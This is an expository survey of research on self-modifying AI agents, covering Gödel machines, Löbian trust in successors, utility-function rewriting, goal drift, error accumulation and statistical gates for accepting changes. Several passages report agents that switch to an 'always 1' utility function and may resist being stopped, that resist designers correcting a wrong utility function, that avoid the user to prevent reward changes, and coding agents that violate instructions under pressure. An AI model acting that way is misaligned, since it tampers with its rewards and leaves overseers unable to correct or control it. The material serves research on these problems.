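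Before it switches, the machine has to show that keeping its present program would do worse. If its theory were inconsistent, the present program might later accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one possible. The machine cannot rule this out, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove any action strictly better than keeping its present program.

This last conclusion is too strong. In the lever example, the maximum reward per step limits what the present program could earn, even if its theory were inconsistent and it happened to find the best rewrite. So the machine can still prove that it should start pressing the lever at once. It does not need to trust the new version's proofs either, because the new version presses the lever without proving anything.

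The analysis shows that a Gödel machine that keeps its theory cannot use the general argument for approving a successor. Rewrites that delete the proof search avoid this problem most easily, because they leave no future proofs to trust. A rewrite that keeps the search may have a far higher value-to-go and still be harder to prove useful. The global optimality theorem doesn't help, because it relies on Schmidhuber's assumption that the machine's theory is consistent, which the machine itself cannot prove and use as a premise.

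### Comparing the new code with the old

The target theorem compares two versions, which seems to avoid part of the difficulty. If the machine stays as it is, it will keep relying on the same theory. Any flaw in that theory would affect both sides of the comparison, so perhaps the machine can ignore the flaw.

The rewrite that speeds up the proof searcher is a good test. The machine can prove that the new version would find the same proofs sooner, and this doesn't require showing that their conclusions are true.

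The machine does need to know whether finding rewrites sooner is good. Suppose the program earns 1 unit per period and the next rewrite it finds will raise this to 6. Installing that rewrite one period earlier adds 5 units. But if the theory is unsound and the rewrite stops the program from earning anything, installing it one period earlier loses 1 unit. To prove that the faster searcher is better, the machine has to rule out the harmful case or show that it is unlikely enough. Here, a greater than one-in-six chance that the proof is right would be enough, but ordinary probability theory does not assign such chances to mathematical claims.

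The comparison works fully if the machine can also match the timing of the two versions' decisions. A new version could find each rewrite early, wait to install it until the old version would have, and use the spare computing time to earn more. As long as this extra work does not affect later rewrites, both versions make the same good or bad changes at the same moments, and the new one earns more in between. The machine can prove this without trusting its theory, but delaying the rewrites gives up the main benefit of a faster search.

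Comparing the new version with the old one helps least when the new version would accept rewrites that the old one would not. The old version has no matching rewrites to compare these with, so the machine has to show that they are good in themselves. The same is true if the machine builds a second machine instead of rewriting itself. The alternative is then to have no second machine, so the machine has to justify even a copy with exactly the same theory, although it never had to justify itself.

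### Leaving part of the system fixed

Another approach is to limit what a new version may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting a second agent think but not act. The first agent then has to approve only the second agent's judgement that a particular action is permissible, which is an easier form of trust. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that it cannot rewrite some parts of its source code.

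In a comment on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about research on agents that trust their successors, a reader proposes a learning algorithm with a fixed top level. This resembles the fixed outer searcher, which never has to approve a change to itself. The reader suspects that it may be easier to show that such a system has desirable properties, and that the rest of it could still become very powerful. The reader also thinks that work on the obstacle matters for systems that improve themselves without such a limit.

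### Trust based on probabilities

Löb's theorem concerns proof, so a natural response is to have agents assign probabilities instead. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, proposed a logic that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that agents using it face the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

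A related idea is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, even when those programs consult the oracle. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes an endless line of agents that each press the button unless the oracle assigns probability 1 to a later agent pressing it. The oracle must always assign probability 1, because if it gave a lower probability that anyone from some agent onward would press, that agent would press and the answer would be wrong. But the button may never be pressed, since the oracle's answers are consistent with one another even if every agent leaves it to the next.

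*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a weaker standard, that of a "heuristic estimator", which estimates a quantity from the arguments it has been given and revises the estimate when given new ones. Such an estimator would trust itself if it raised its estimate on learning that an argument for a large value exists, before being given the argument. The paper describes this as plausible because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to estimates that later arguments can overturn. It does not present an estimator that provably has this property.

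### Agents with no reason to change

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove several results for agents that maximise expected utility. They say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, so the property repeats from one moment to the next like a pattern of tiles. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation.

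In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. If utility depends only on what the agent outwardly does, every plan that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation has settled everything in advance, leaving no later decision to trust. They want results that respect the Vingean principle, according to which an agent must be able to trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict.

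The other version chooses one response at a time, given its beliefs about its other responses, so it can get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice. Between the two presses, someone erases its memory of the first choice but tells it that this is the second try. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks the chance that its other choice is red is more than two in three, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. It may then end up with $5 instead of $10. Like changes C and D earlier, the two green choices help only together, so the agent would benefit from rewriting itself to choose green both times.

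Demski and colleagues have to exclude such cases by assumption. Their main theorem also assumes that each self-modification fixes the response to just one other situation, and that forcing a response this way has the same expected utility as choosing it. The agent knows that it will follow its decision rule later, but it doesn't know which action the rule will select. Under these assumptions and one more, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

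The further assumption is that the agent estimates the value of its best future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. They also acknowledge that the restrictions on self-modification are severe, and they only sketch their proofs.

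The theorem answers only part of the question that a self-improving system faces, because it concerns an agent that has no reason to change. The agent can calculate expected utilities without using time or memory, so it has nothing to gain from a faster or better way of thinking. Most of the rewrites that a Gödel machine searches for are improvements of that kind.

A later working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax the strongest assumption. It shows that if the agent misjudges the value of its best future choice by at most $\varepsilon$, no self-modification can look better than the best alternative by more than $\varepsilon$. For an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the results, the note argues that the average error approaches zero. The note still needs either an assumption about how the agent's choices in different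 situations depend on one another or a requirement that the agent keep exploring.

An agent's average error rate can approach zero even if it never stops making mistakes. If it misjudged a change in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its average error rate after a thousand rounds would be only 0.3%. This may be acceptable if the agent can undo each change. But if a mistake deletes the part that learns, there may be no later rounds in which to correct it.

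### Checking a successor instead of trusting it

A system could also test each proposed version instead of trusting its later versions in general. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this testing can be done by an automatic gate, a procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects each update. The paper proves that if the candidates can be arbitrary programs, no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

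The proof uses a score of 1 for a program that stops and outputs 1, and 0 for any other program. The current program outputs 0. The candidate runs the gate on itself, then acts so that the gate's decision is wrong. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1 and would have been an improvement. Letting the gate decide partly at random does not help if its chance of error on each candidate must stay below one in three. Keeping the gate's code secret makes such a candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

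A gate can meet either requirement alone. Moser and colleagues give the Gödel machine as the standard example of a gate that accepts only what it can prove. If its proof system is sound, the machine accepts only improvements, but it misses infinitely many of them. Proving that a candidate beats the current program may require proving that the current program will run forever without producing an answer, and no proof system can do this in every case where it is true. Only an outside observer can assert that the gate is sound, because by Löb's theorem the machine cannot prove the soundness of its own theory.

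A gate can meet both requirements if it runs each candidate for a fixed number of steps, considers a fixed number of candidates and accepts one that scores higher within those limits. The contrary candidate no longer causes trouble, because it runs out of time before it can finish running the gate. The construction in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited horizon, so the system doesn't have to prove its own soundness.

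A gate of this kind doesn't have to rely on a new version's reasoning, but it doesn't test what happens after the time limit. A gate that ran both versions for three periods would accept change A, which deletes the search, even if the program then had to run for a hundred periods.

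## Which goals judge a change, and how errors accumulate

Testing an old program against a new one works only if the same measure applies to both. If a rewrite changes the utility function, it can be an improvement under one version's function but not under the other's.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility at each step is a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether it made a legal move and whether either side has just won. Because of a bug, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. No rewrite could be better according to the new function, since every later step gets the maximum, but the rewrite is harmful according to the old one because the new agent has no reason to choose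 good moves.

### Judging by the present utility function

Schmidhuber considered whether a Gödel machine could adopt a "bogus" utility function that predicts big rewards in the near future without justification. He answered that it could not, because it would first have to prove that the rewrite is useful according to its present utility function, not the new one.

The machine may still change its utility function, and even its target theorem, if it can prove that the new versions are better by the standard of the old ones. For example, a new utility function might lead to the same choices but be faster to calculate. The machine would then use the new function to judge all later rewrites, so the proof has to account for those too.

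This rule protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it. If utility is the sum of rewards, a machine could raise it by tampering with the device that sends them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their results, which don't rule out the chess agent altering the chess program to get a high reward without winning.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard reached a conclusion similar to Schmidhuber's without requiring proofs. He showed that an agent will not change its utility function if it judges the future by its current one and modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop the requirement of a strict gain and compare this agent with two others.

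### Three ways to value the same rewrite

In their model, the agent can replace its policy or its utility function at every step. It discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Utility is at most 1 per step, so the discounted total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The value $Q$ of a choice is the utility of the present step plus the discounted value of what follows. Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents calculate it differently:

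$$Q^{he} = E\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{he,\pi}\right] \qquad Q^{ig} = E\left[u_t + \gamma V^{ig,\pi}\right] \qquad Q^{re} = E\left[u_t + \gamma V^{re,\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is the present utility function, $u_{t+1}$ is the one the agent has just chosen for the next step, and $V$ is the value of the later steps. The superscript on $V$ is the policy the agent expects to follow in those steps, either the present policy $\pi$ or the newly chosen $\pi_{t+1}$. A hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have by then. The other two agents use the present function throughout, but only the realistic agent takes into account that a rewrite changes how it will act.

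Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the total is at most 10. Playing chess well earns an average of 0.5 per step and playing carelessly earns 0.1. The table shows how each agent values future steps.

| Agent | Keeps its utility function | Switches to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, always switching to the constant function is optimal because it gives the highest possible total. After switching, the agent may care only about surviving to keep getting maximum utility, which could make it hard to stop. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to every self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident.

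A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy installs only policies that act equally well by its original utility function. Suppose it installed a policy that would choose a worse action after some observation. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so the new policy would have a lower expected utility than the old one. Installing it would contradict the assumption that the agent's starting policy was optimal. The same argument then applies to each later step.

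The theorem covers only situations the agent can reach, so a new policy may contain harmful instructions for other situations. It also assumes that neither the environment's responses nor the utility function depends on self-modification itself. The agent can make any modification at any time, knows what each one would do, and calculates without error or delay. Like the agents Demski and colleagues studied, it gains nothing from a faster way of thinking. The theorem therefore shows that the ability to self-modify does not harm a perfect agent, but it does not establish how an imperfect agent should use that ability.

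Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A policy takes the whole history as input, so a program can behave differently after every new experience without changing its policy.

### Whether rational agents must keep their goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions still pursue it. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the claim that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent has not yet failed to pursue a goal before abandoning it, and has no reason to pursue it afterwards because the goal is no longer its own. The agent therefore never fails to take the means to a goal it has. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely.

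Their argument does not contradict the theorem about realistic agents. A realistic agent uses its current utility function to decide whether to rewrite itself, and that function counts everything its successor would do. The theorem describes how such an agent chooses, whether or not rationality requires anyone to choose that way. The hedonistic agent also maximises a quantity consistently, but it gives up its goal at the first opportunity.

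### When the original goal is wrong

A fixed standard also preserves mistakes. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers specify the wrong utility function and later want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If the designers intend the function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent may prefer to stop that learning, because its current function assigns no value to satisfying a different one.

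They also warn that a realistic agent may remove its own tendency to explore. Trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility as the agent calculates it from its current beliefs, which may be wrong. Like change A, this rewrite deletes a search, but an agent that calculates over the whole future can still choose it, because it underestimates what it would find by exploring.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of agent that plan with their present reward function. One kind considers that a later change in the function will change its behaviour, while the other ignores this. In one of the paper's examples, an agent of the first kind avoids the user, who could change its reward function, and gathers rocks. An agent of the second kind should be indifferent to changes in its reward function, for the same reason as Everitt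 and colleagues' ignorant agents. It would let a user correct the function but would also do nothing to stop an accident from corrupting it.

### A series of acceptable steps

A realistic agent keeps its goals because it foresees what its successors will do. An agent that looks only one change ahead can gradually lose its goals, even if it judges every change by its current utility function. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with a thought experiment about Gandhi.

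Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he does not want anyone to die. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He accepts because he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. He then gets the same offer repeatedly.

The original Gandhi might take five pills and no more. But the man who decides about the sixth has only 95% of the original reluctance, so he cares a little less about losing another 5%. If every version of Gandhi accepts a successor who is 5% more violent, he eventually becomes the murderer the original Gandhi refused to become.

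Small losses add up quickly even if they never remove a goal completely. If each step keeps 95% of the remaining weight on the original goal, the share left after 20 steps is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. It falls below half after 14 steps. If each step keeps 99%, the share takes about 102 steps to fall to 36%.

A simple formula shows how each step can look good to the version that takes it. Suppose that every version of Gandhi values $n$ more pills at $n - n^2/10$ units. The first term is the money, and the second is the loss from becoming $n$ pills more violent than he is now. Five more pills are then always the best number, and the next pill by itself is always worth 0.9. The original Gandhi would value the running total as follows:

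| Pills taken | Value to the original Gandhi |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | −20 |
| 100 | −900 |

If the original Gandhi looks only at the next pill, he takes it, and so does every later version. If he follows the global rule and foresees that his successors will take all 100, he refuses the first pill, since 0 is better than −900. This avoids the disaster but gives up the 2.5 units he could have gained by stopping at five.

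### Committing to a stopping point

Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit to a boundary in advance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a boundary a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of an arbitrary point that people treat as special.

The commitment has to bind Gandhi even after he stops agreeing with it. After five pills, he would prefer a boundary at 90%, for the same kind of reason that the original Gandhi preferred 95%. In the example, he values five more pills at 2.5 units, so the commitment holds only if he values the threatened possessions at more than that.

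The commitment must also be very reliable. If it fails with probability $p$, and failure means he takes all 100 pills, its expected value is $2.5(1-p) - 900p$. This is positive only if $p$ is below about 1 in 360. If the commitment is less reliable than that, he should refuse the first pill, even though that pill would change him only a little.

A self-modifying program could commit itself to its utility function by making the function impossible to overwrite, but then no one could correct a mistake in it. Locking the function later leaves more time for corrections, but also more time for drift. If the program can't distinguish a correction from drift, someone outside it has to decide which changes to allow.

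Removing a bad change may not restore the earlier behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a test in which agents based on two small language models worked with an edited description of themselves and built up 50 items of memory before the original description was restored. Their answers still differed from those of an unedited agent afterwards. On three of four measures, the difference was 97% to 98% as large as with the edit alone, and on the fourth it was even larger. The paper hypothesizes that the memories carried the change forward, but the cause remains uncertain because this was a single run and the memories had added little drift of their own.

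Preferences can shift without pills or rewrites. In another of Alexander's examples, a man playing a computer game plans to stop at midnight. At midnight he cares a lot about the next ten minutes and hardly distinguishes between later times, so he plays until 12:10. He keeps making the same choice until sunrise. A fixed discount factor avoids this inconsistency because the relative weight of two future moments stays the same as they approach. But it does not protect an agent whose choices are slightly inaccurate.

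### Small errors in choosing a successor

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak study such agents in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They start from Everitt and colleagues' model but allow the agent to fall short of the best expected total by up to $\varepsilon$. The question is how much utility it can lose from some later step $t$ onwards, compared with going back to its original policy at that point. The answer is at most

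$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The bound holds because a loss of $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at launch. This discounted loss can be at most $\varepsilon$, so $\delta$ can be at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The second term is the most that any agent could lose.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum total of 10. The possible loss is 0.29 at step 11, 2.36 at step 31, and the entire total from step 45 onward. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. It can earn 1 or 0 at each step, and every version installs a slightly different successor. The first 44 versions earn 1 and all later ones earn 0. Measured from launch, earning 0 forever after step 44 reduces the discounted total by only 0.097, which is within the permitted error of 0.1.

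Greater accuracy delays the collapse but does not prevent it. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 100 moves the point of total loss from step 45 to step 89. Giving more weight to the future delays it longer. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error still at 1% of the maximum, total loss becomes possible only around step 460.

An agent that cares only about discounted utility has lost almost nothing. The deterioration matters if the designers care about the distant future and used discounting only to make the calculation manageable. Tětek and colleagues expect this to be the usual reason for discounting.

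### Errors that do not grow

The paper also examines agents that choose perfectly but have the wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the environment or the wrong discount factor. Their possible losses stay the same over time. The table gives upper limits on the loss for a discount factor of 0.9.

| Imperfection | Size in the example | Limit at step 1 | Limit at step 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate choices | Total up to 0.1 below the best | 0.1 | 10 |
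| Inaccurate utility function | Wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Inaccurate beliefs | Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Too much discounting | 0.9 where 0.99 is correct | 87 | 87 |

The first three rows are out of 10. The last is out of 100, because the correct factor of 0.99 allows a larger total.

An agent that chooses perfectly but has inaccurate knowledge never makes a rewrite that it judges harmful. By its own estimate, its successors are therefore as good as it was, and that estimate is never far from the truth. For example, suppose that one action is truly worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but the agent's utility function rates both at 0.99. The agent may choose the worse action every time and lose 0.02 per step, but it has no tendency to rewrite itself into something even worse.

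A loss that stays constant can still be large. Suppose an agent must choose between earning 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, and earning nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2. Choosing the first option is close to the greedy rule's mistake, but here the agent calculates correctly and the discount factor alone causes the mistake.

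If an agent combines several imperfections, the limits add up. Any inaccuracy in its choices is enough to make the total limit grow exponentially.

### How far the result carries

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will perform this badly. In their model, the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, and people cannot correct it. They limit the size of each error but do not specify how likely errors are. An agent whose mistakes were random, and as likely to help its successors as to harm them, could behave quite differently.

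The contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves also depends on what the error limit covers. A fixed program written to stop working at step 45 would lose just as much. The comparison excludes such a program if fixed programs must stay within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every situation they reach, which is how the paper informally describes its agents. The self-modifying agent in the example meets the limit at launch, but its successors don't. If every successor had to meet the same limit when it took over, the loss could never exceed $\varepsilon$.

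The exponential growth comes from discounting. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents with a fixed lifetime and no discounting, but don't do so themselves. Their proof carries over directly to such agents. If every period counts equally, a later loss counts in full when the agent is judged at launch, so an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best total for its whole life can't lose more than $\varepsilon$ at any later stage. The difficulty is then achieving that accuracy over a whole lifetime.

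People could also check and correct successors, provided that the agent can still learn from correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that self-edits which improve performance can undermine this ability, because an agent that keeps enlarging the range of models it can represent may eventually be unable to generalise from a limited number of corrections to new cases. By that argument, designers need to protect an agent's ability to learn as well as its goals.

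Evidence from working systems is still limited, and some drift occurs without self-modification. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on conflicts between instructions and values such as security and privacy. The agents tended to violate instructions that opposed these values, increasingly as a task went on and particularly under pressure. They resisted pressure to act against the values. A study of self-modifying agents would have to separate this drift from any drift caused by the rewrites.

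*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) let agents revise written statements of their values after each round of work, with ten runs for each set of values. The range of the six groups' average final scores was three times as wide when the statements stayed fixed as when the agents could revise them. On a preliminary reading, the revised statements had become longer and more specific to the task. This suggests that the agents' stated values moved towards whatever the task rewarded. But the statements were instructions to a language model, not utility functions, and the experiment compared scores without testing whether the revisions were acceptable under the original values.

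## Judging changes by their measured long-run results

A system that cannot prove what a change will do can make the change, measure the results and undo it if they are poor. It has to decide how long to measure and what to compare the results with. Change C, for example, lowers earnings until the system also makes change D, so it looks bad as long as the system measures it alone.

In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) proposed the success-story algorithm, which credits each change with all the reward that follows it, including reward from later changes.

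### The success-story algorithm

The learner has a single life, and its clock never restarts. Time spent on learning or testing counts like any other time. $R(t)$ is the total reward up to time $t$.

The learner records its changes on a stack, a list from which the newest entry is removed first. Before each change, it saves the parts of its policy that the change will overwrite. It also runs occasional checks, and after each one it adds a tag to the stack with the current time and total reward. Changes made between two checks share a tag, so the algorithm keeps or undoes them together.

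A check at time $t$ has these steps:

1. If the stack contains no tag, add one and finish.
2. Otherwise, calculate the average reward per time step since the newest tag, at time $t'$, and since the tag below it, at time $t''$. If there is no tag below, use the start of life, $t'' = 0$.
3. If the average since the newest tag is higher, add a new tag and finish.
4. If not, restore everything saved above the newest tag, remove that tag and return to step 1.

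The comparison in step 3 is

$$\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'} \;>\; \frac{R(t)-R(t'')}{t-t''}$$

Let $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_V$ be the times of the older tags that survive the check. They satisfy the success-story criterion:

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} \;<\; \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} \;<\; \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} \;<\; \cdots \;<\; \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}$$

The average reward since each surviving change is therefore higher than the average since the previous surviving change. A learner that never changes anything also meets the criterion, because it has no changes to compare.

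Suppose a learner makes one change at time 40, when its total reward is 20, and another at time 70, when the total is 65. The table shows its average reward at two later checks.

| Average reward since | Time 75, total 77 | Time 100, total 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 77/75 = 1.03 | 100/100 = 1.00 |
| First change | 57/35 = 1.63 | 80/60 = 1.33 |
| Second change | 12/5 = 2.40 | 35/30 = 1.17 |

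At time 75 the averages increase down the column, so the algorithm keeps both changes. By time 100 the average since the second change has fallen below the average since the first, so the algorithm undoes the second change. It keeps the first because 1.33 is more than 1.00.

A system that tested the second change only once, at time 75, would have kept it permanently. The success-story algorithm keeps a change only until the next check, when the change has to pass again.

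Whether a change is kept can depend on when the program checks it. Suppose a program earns 10 per period for ten periods and then installs C, which lowers its earnings to 9. Two periods later it installs D, and earnings rise to 15. A check just before the program installs D undoes C, because the program has averaged 9 since installing C and 9.8 over its whole life. If the first check comes one period after D, the program has averaged 11 since installing C, compared with 10.2 over its life, and both changes stay.

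No fixed schedule of checks suits every task, since a reward may arrive long after the change that made it possible. Schmidhuber and colleagues let the policy influence when checks happen, so the learner can learn to postpone them. They concede that the algorithm appears greedy, because it keeps whichever policy has the best measured record, but note that the learner can adjust how greedy it is. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber calls the framework a basis for "learning how to learn", because a change's success depends on the later changes it prepares for.

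### The original experiments

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to find goals in a maze of 23 by 23 squares, and the number of goals rose from four to seven during the run. The learner searched for programs to steer the agent, giving likelier programs more time, much as the Gödel machine's proof searcher does. After each success, it raised the probabilities of the instructions in the successful program. The success-story algorithm could undo these changes.

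The learner needed 873,000 steps for the whole run with the algorithm and 1.82 million without it. At the end, 63 adjustments were still in force with the algorithm, compared with 996 without it.

The fifth goal shows why undoing changes helped. The learner found the shortest program that reached this goal and adjusted its probabilities to favour it. These adjustments helped with the fifth goal but slowed the search for the sixth, because they made the different final instruction it needed unlikely. After a long time without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some of the adjustments, and the learner found the sixth goal sooner.

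Schmidhuber and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each method, so these figures compare well-tuned systems. The algorithm also made tuning less important. With it, the learner solved every task at all the rates they tried, from 0.01 to 0.95. A learner that kept its adjustments as new goals arrived but did not use the algorithm failed on many goals at high rates.

In another experiment, the learner's own program made the changes. One of its seven instructions could raise the probability of any instruction, including itself, at a chosen place in the program. The learner had to calculate a series of increasingly difficult formulas, ending with $(x+y-z)^8$. It mastered the last one after about 100 million trials. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about $10^{17}$. Of roughly 500,000 self-modifications, only about 200 survived. The learner made self-modification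 much more frequent early in the run and less frequent near the end, when it had little left to learn.

The comparison with random search doesn't show how much the success-story algorithm contributed, because the learner also benefited from practising on easier formulas first. The maze experiment is better evidence, since it compares the same learner with and without the algorithm.

### What the measurements can miss

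The reward after a change also depends on the environment. Suppose reward rises from 1 to 2 per step at time 50 for reasons unrelated to the program. If the learner makes a useless change at that moment, the average reward after it is 2, higher than the lifetime average, so the algorithm keeps the change. If reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, the algorithm undoes every change, including any that slowed the decline. Schmidhuber and colleagues say the method makes little sense in such environments.

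Judging changes by their measured long-run results can still work when the environment becomes harder. In a related experiment, three agents chased one another, and each gained a point for catching its prey and lost one for being caught. All three were learning, so each agent's task kept getting harder. Even so, each found a series of changes followed by smaller and smaller average losses.

The learner has only one lifetime, so it measures each change once and cannot rerun the same period without the change to check whether a good result was luck. Undoing a change restores the old policy but does not reverse what the change did to the world. If a change led a robot to use up its fuel or break a sensor, the old policy has to continue without them.

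The algorithm compares changes with the learner's past, so it cannot detect a missed opportunity. Change A, which deletes the search, raises earnings at once, so the average since A is always higher than the lifetime average. A therefore passes every check, even if the search would soon have found B. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that no method, including theirs, is guaranteed to find the policy with the highest total reward in every environment.

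### Testing many candidates

A system can reduce the role of luck by testing each candidate many times before installing it. But if it tests enough candidates, some worthless ones will pass. With a 5% error rate, about five of 100 worthless candidates will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, address this with a "Statistical Gödel Machine", which replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. One component proposes a change. Another runs the current version and the candidate under matching conditions, such as the same random seed, and records the difference in score for each pair. A gate then accepts the candidate only if a lower bound on its average gain is above zero. One of the bounds they use is

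$$\hat{\mu} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

- $\hat{\mu}$ is the average measured gain over $n$ independent pairs.
- $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest possible differences.
- $\delta$ is the error rate, which is the highest permitted chance that the true average gain is below the bound.

The machine divides a lifetime error budget among its tests. If the shares add up to 5%, the chance of ever accepting a harmful change is at most 5%. Dividing 5% equally among 100 candidates leaves 0.05% for each. By the formula, a candidate with the same average gain then needs about 2.5 times as many pairs to pass as it would at 5%.

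A machine that may run indefinitely cannot divide its budget equally among candidates. In a later version of the paper, the $k$th candidate to reach the main test gets $1/(k(k+1))$ of the budget. These shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) never add up to more than 1. Candidates that fail a quick screening test use none of the budget.

The gate can also use a test that works like betting. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake by 1.2 whenever the candidate beats the current version and by 0.8 whenever the candidate loses. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the expected stake never grows, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate can therefore stop testing as soon as the stake reaches 20.

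The 2025 version used this test incorrectly, because the stake carried over from one candidate to the next. A good candidate could leave a stake of 19, and a harmful one could then pass after a single lucky result. In the later version's calculations, the stake starts at 1 for every candidate.

### What the statistical gate achieved

The 2025 experiments mostly concerned settings for training other systems. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, the gate rejected nine of ten rounds of proposals and accepted one change that raised accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 pairs. On ImageNet-100, a subset of a larger image collection, one change seemed to raise accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in short screening runs but lowered it by about 4 points in longer runs, so the gate rejected it.

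The rejection shows the value of a second, longer test. The acceptance is less secure. Accuracy differences can range from −100 to 100 points, so with 30 pairs and a 10% error rate, the formula above requires an average gain of about 39 points. Certifying a gain of 5.5 points would take about 1,500 pairs. The improvement may well be real, but certifying it with so few pairs requires stronger assumptions about the possible differences. In the later version, Wu and colleagues say that the bounds they had shown for two other acceptances do not certify an improvement.

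The later version also includes simulations in which the true value of every change is known. Each run has 40 rounds. About a quarter of the candidate changes are strongly useful, a fifth slightly useful, three in ten worthless and the rest harmful. The table compares a 5% error rate for each test with a 5% error budget for the whole run, over 2,000 runs of each kind.

| Strong gain | Where the 5% applies | Runs that accepted a worthless or harmful change | Useful changes per run | Final utility |
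|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Each test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Whole run | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | Each test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Whole run | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The budget greatly reduced false acceptances, but when gains were small it also eliminated about three quarters of the improvement. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of worthless changes rather than harmful ones. Even when each test allowed a 5% chance of false acceptance, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change. The budget would be more useful if a single bad change could do great damage.

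Most of the protection came from having a main test. In another experiment, a program chose settings for a numerical integration method. At one accuracy requirement, 76.5% of runs accepted a harmful change when the program relied on the quick screening test alone. None did when it also used a main test, whether or not it had an overall budget.

The declining shares make later changes harder to accept. For a candidate with a true gain of 0.10, the chance of passing the tenth main test was 4.6%, compared with 28.7% when each test had the full 5%. No test with the same share and at most 512 observations could raise the 4.6% chance above 14.6%.

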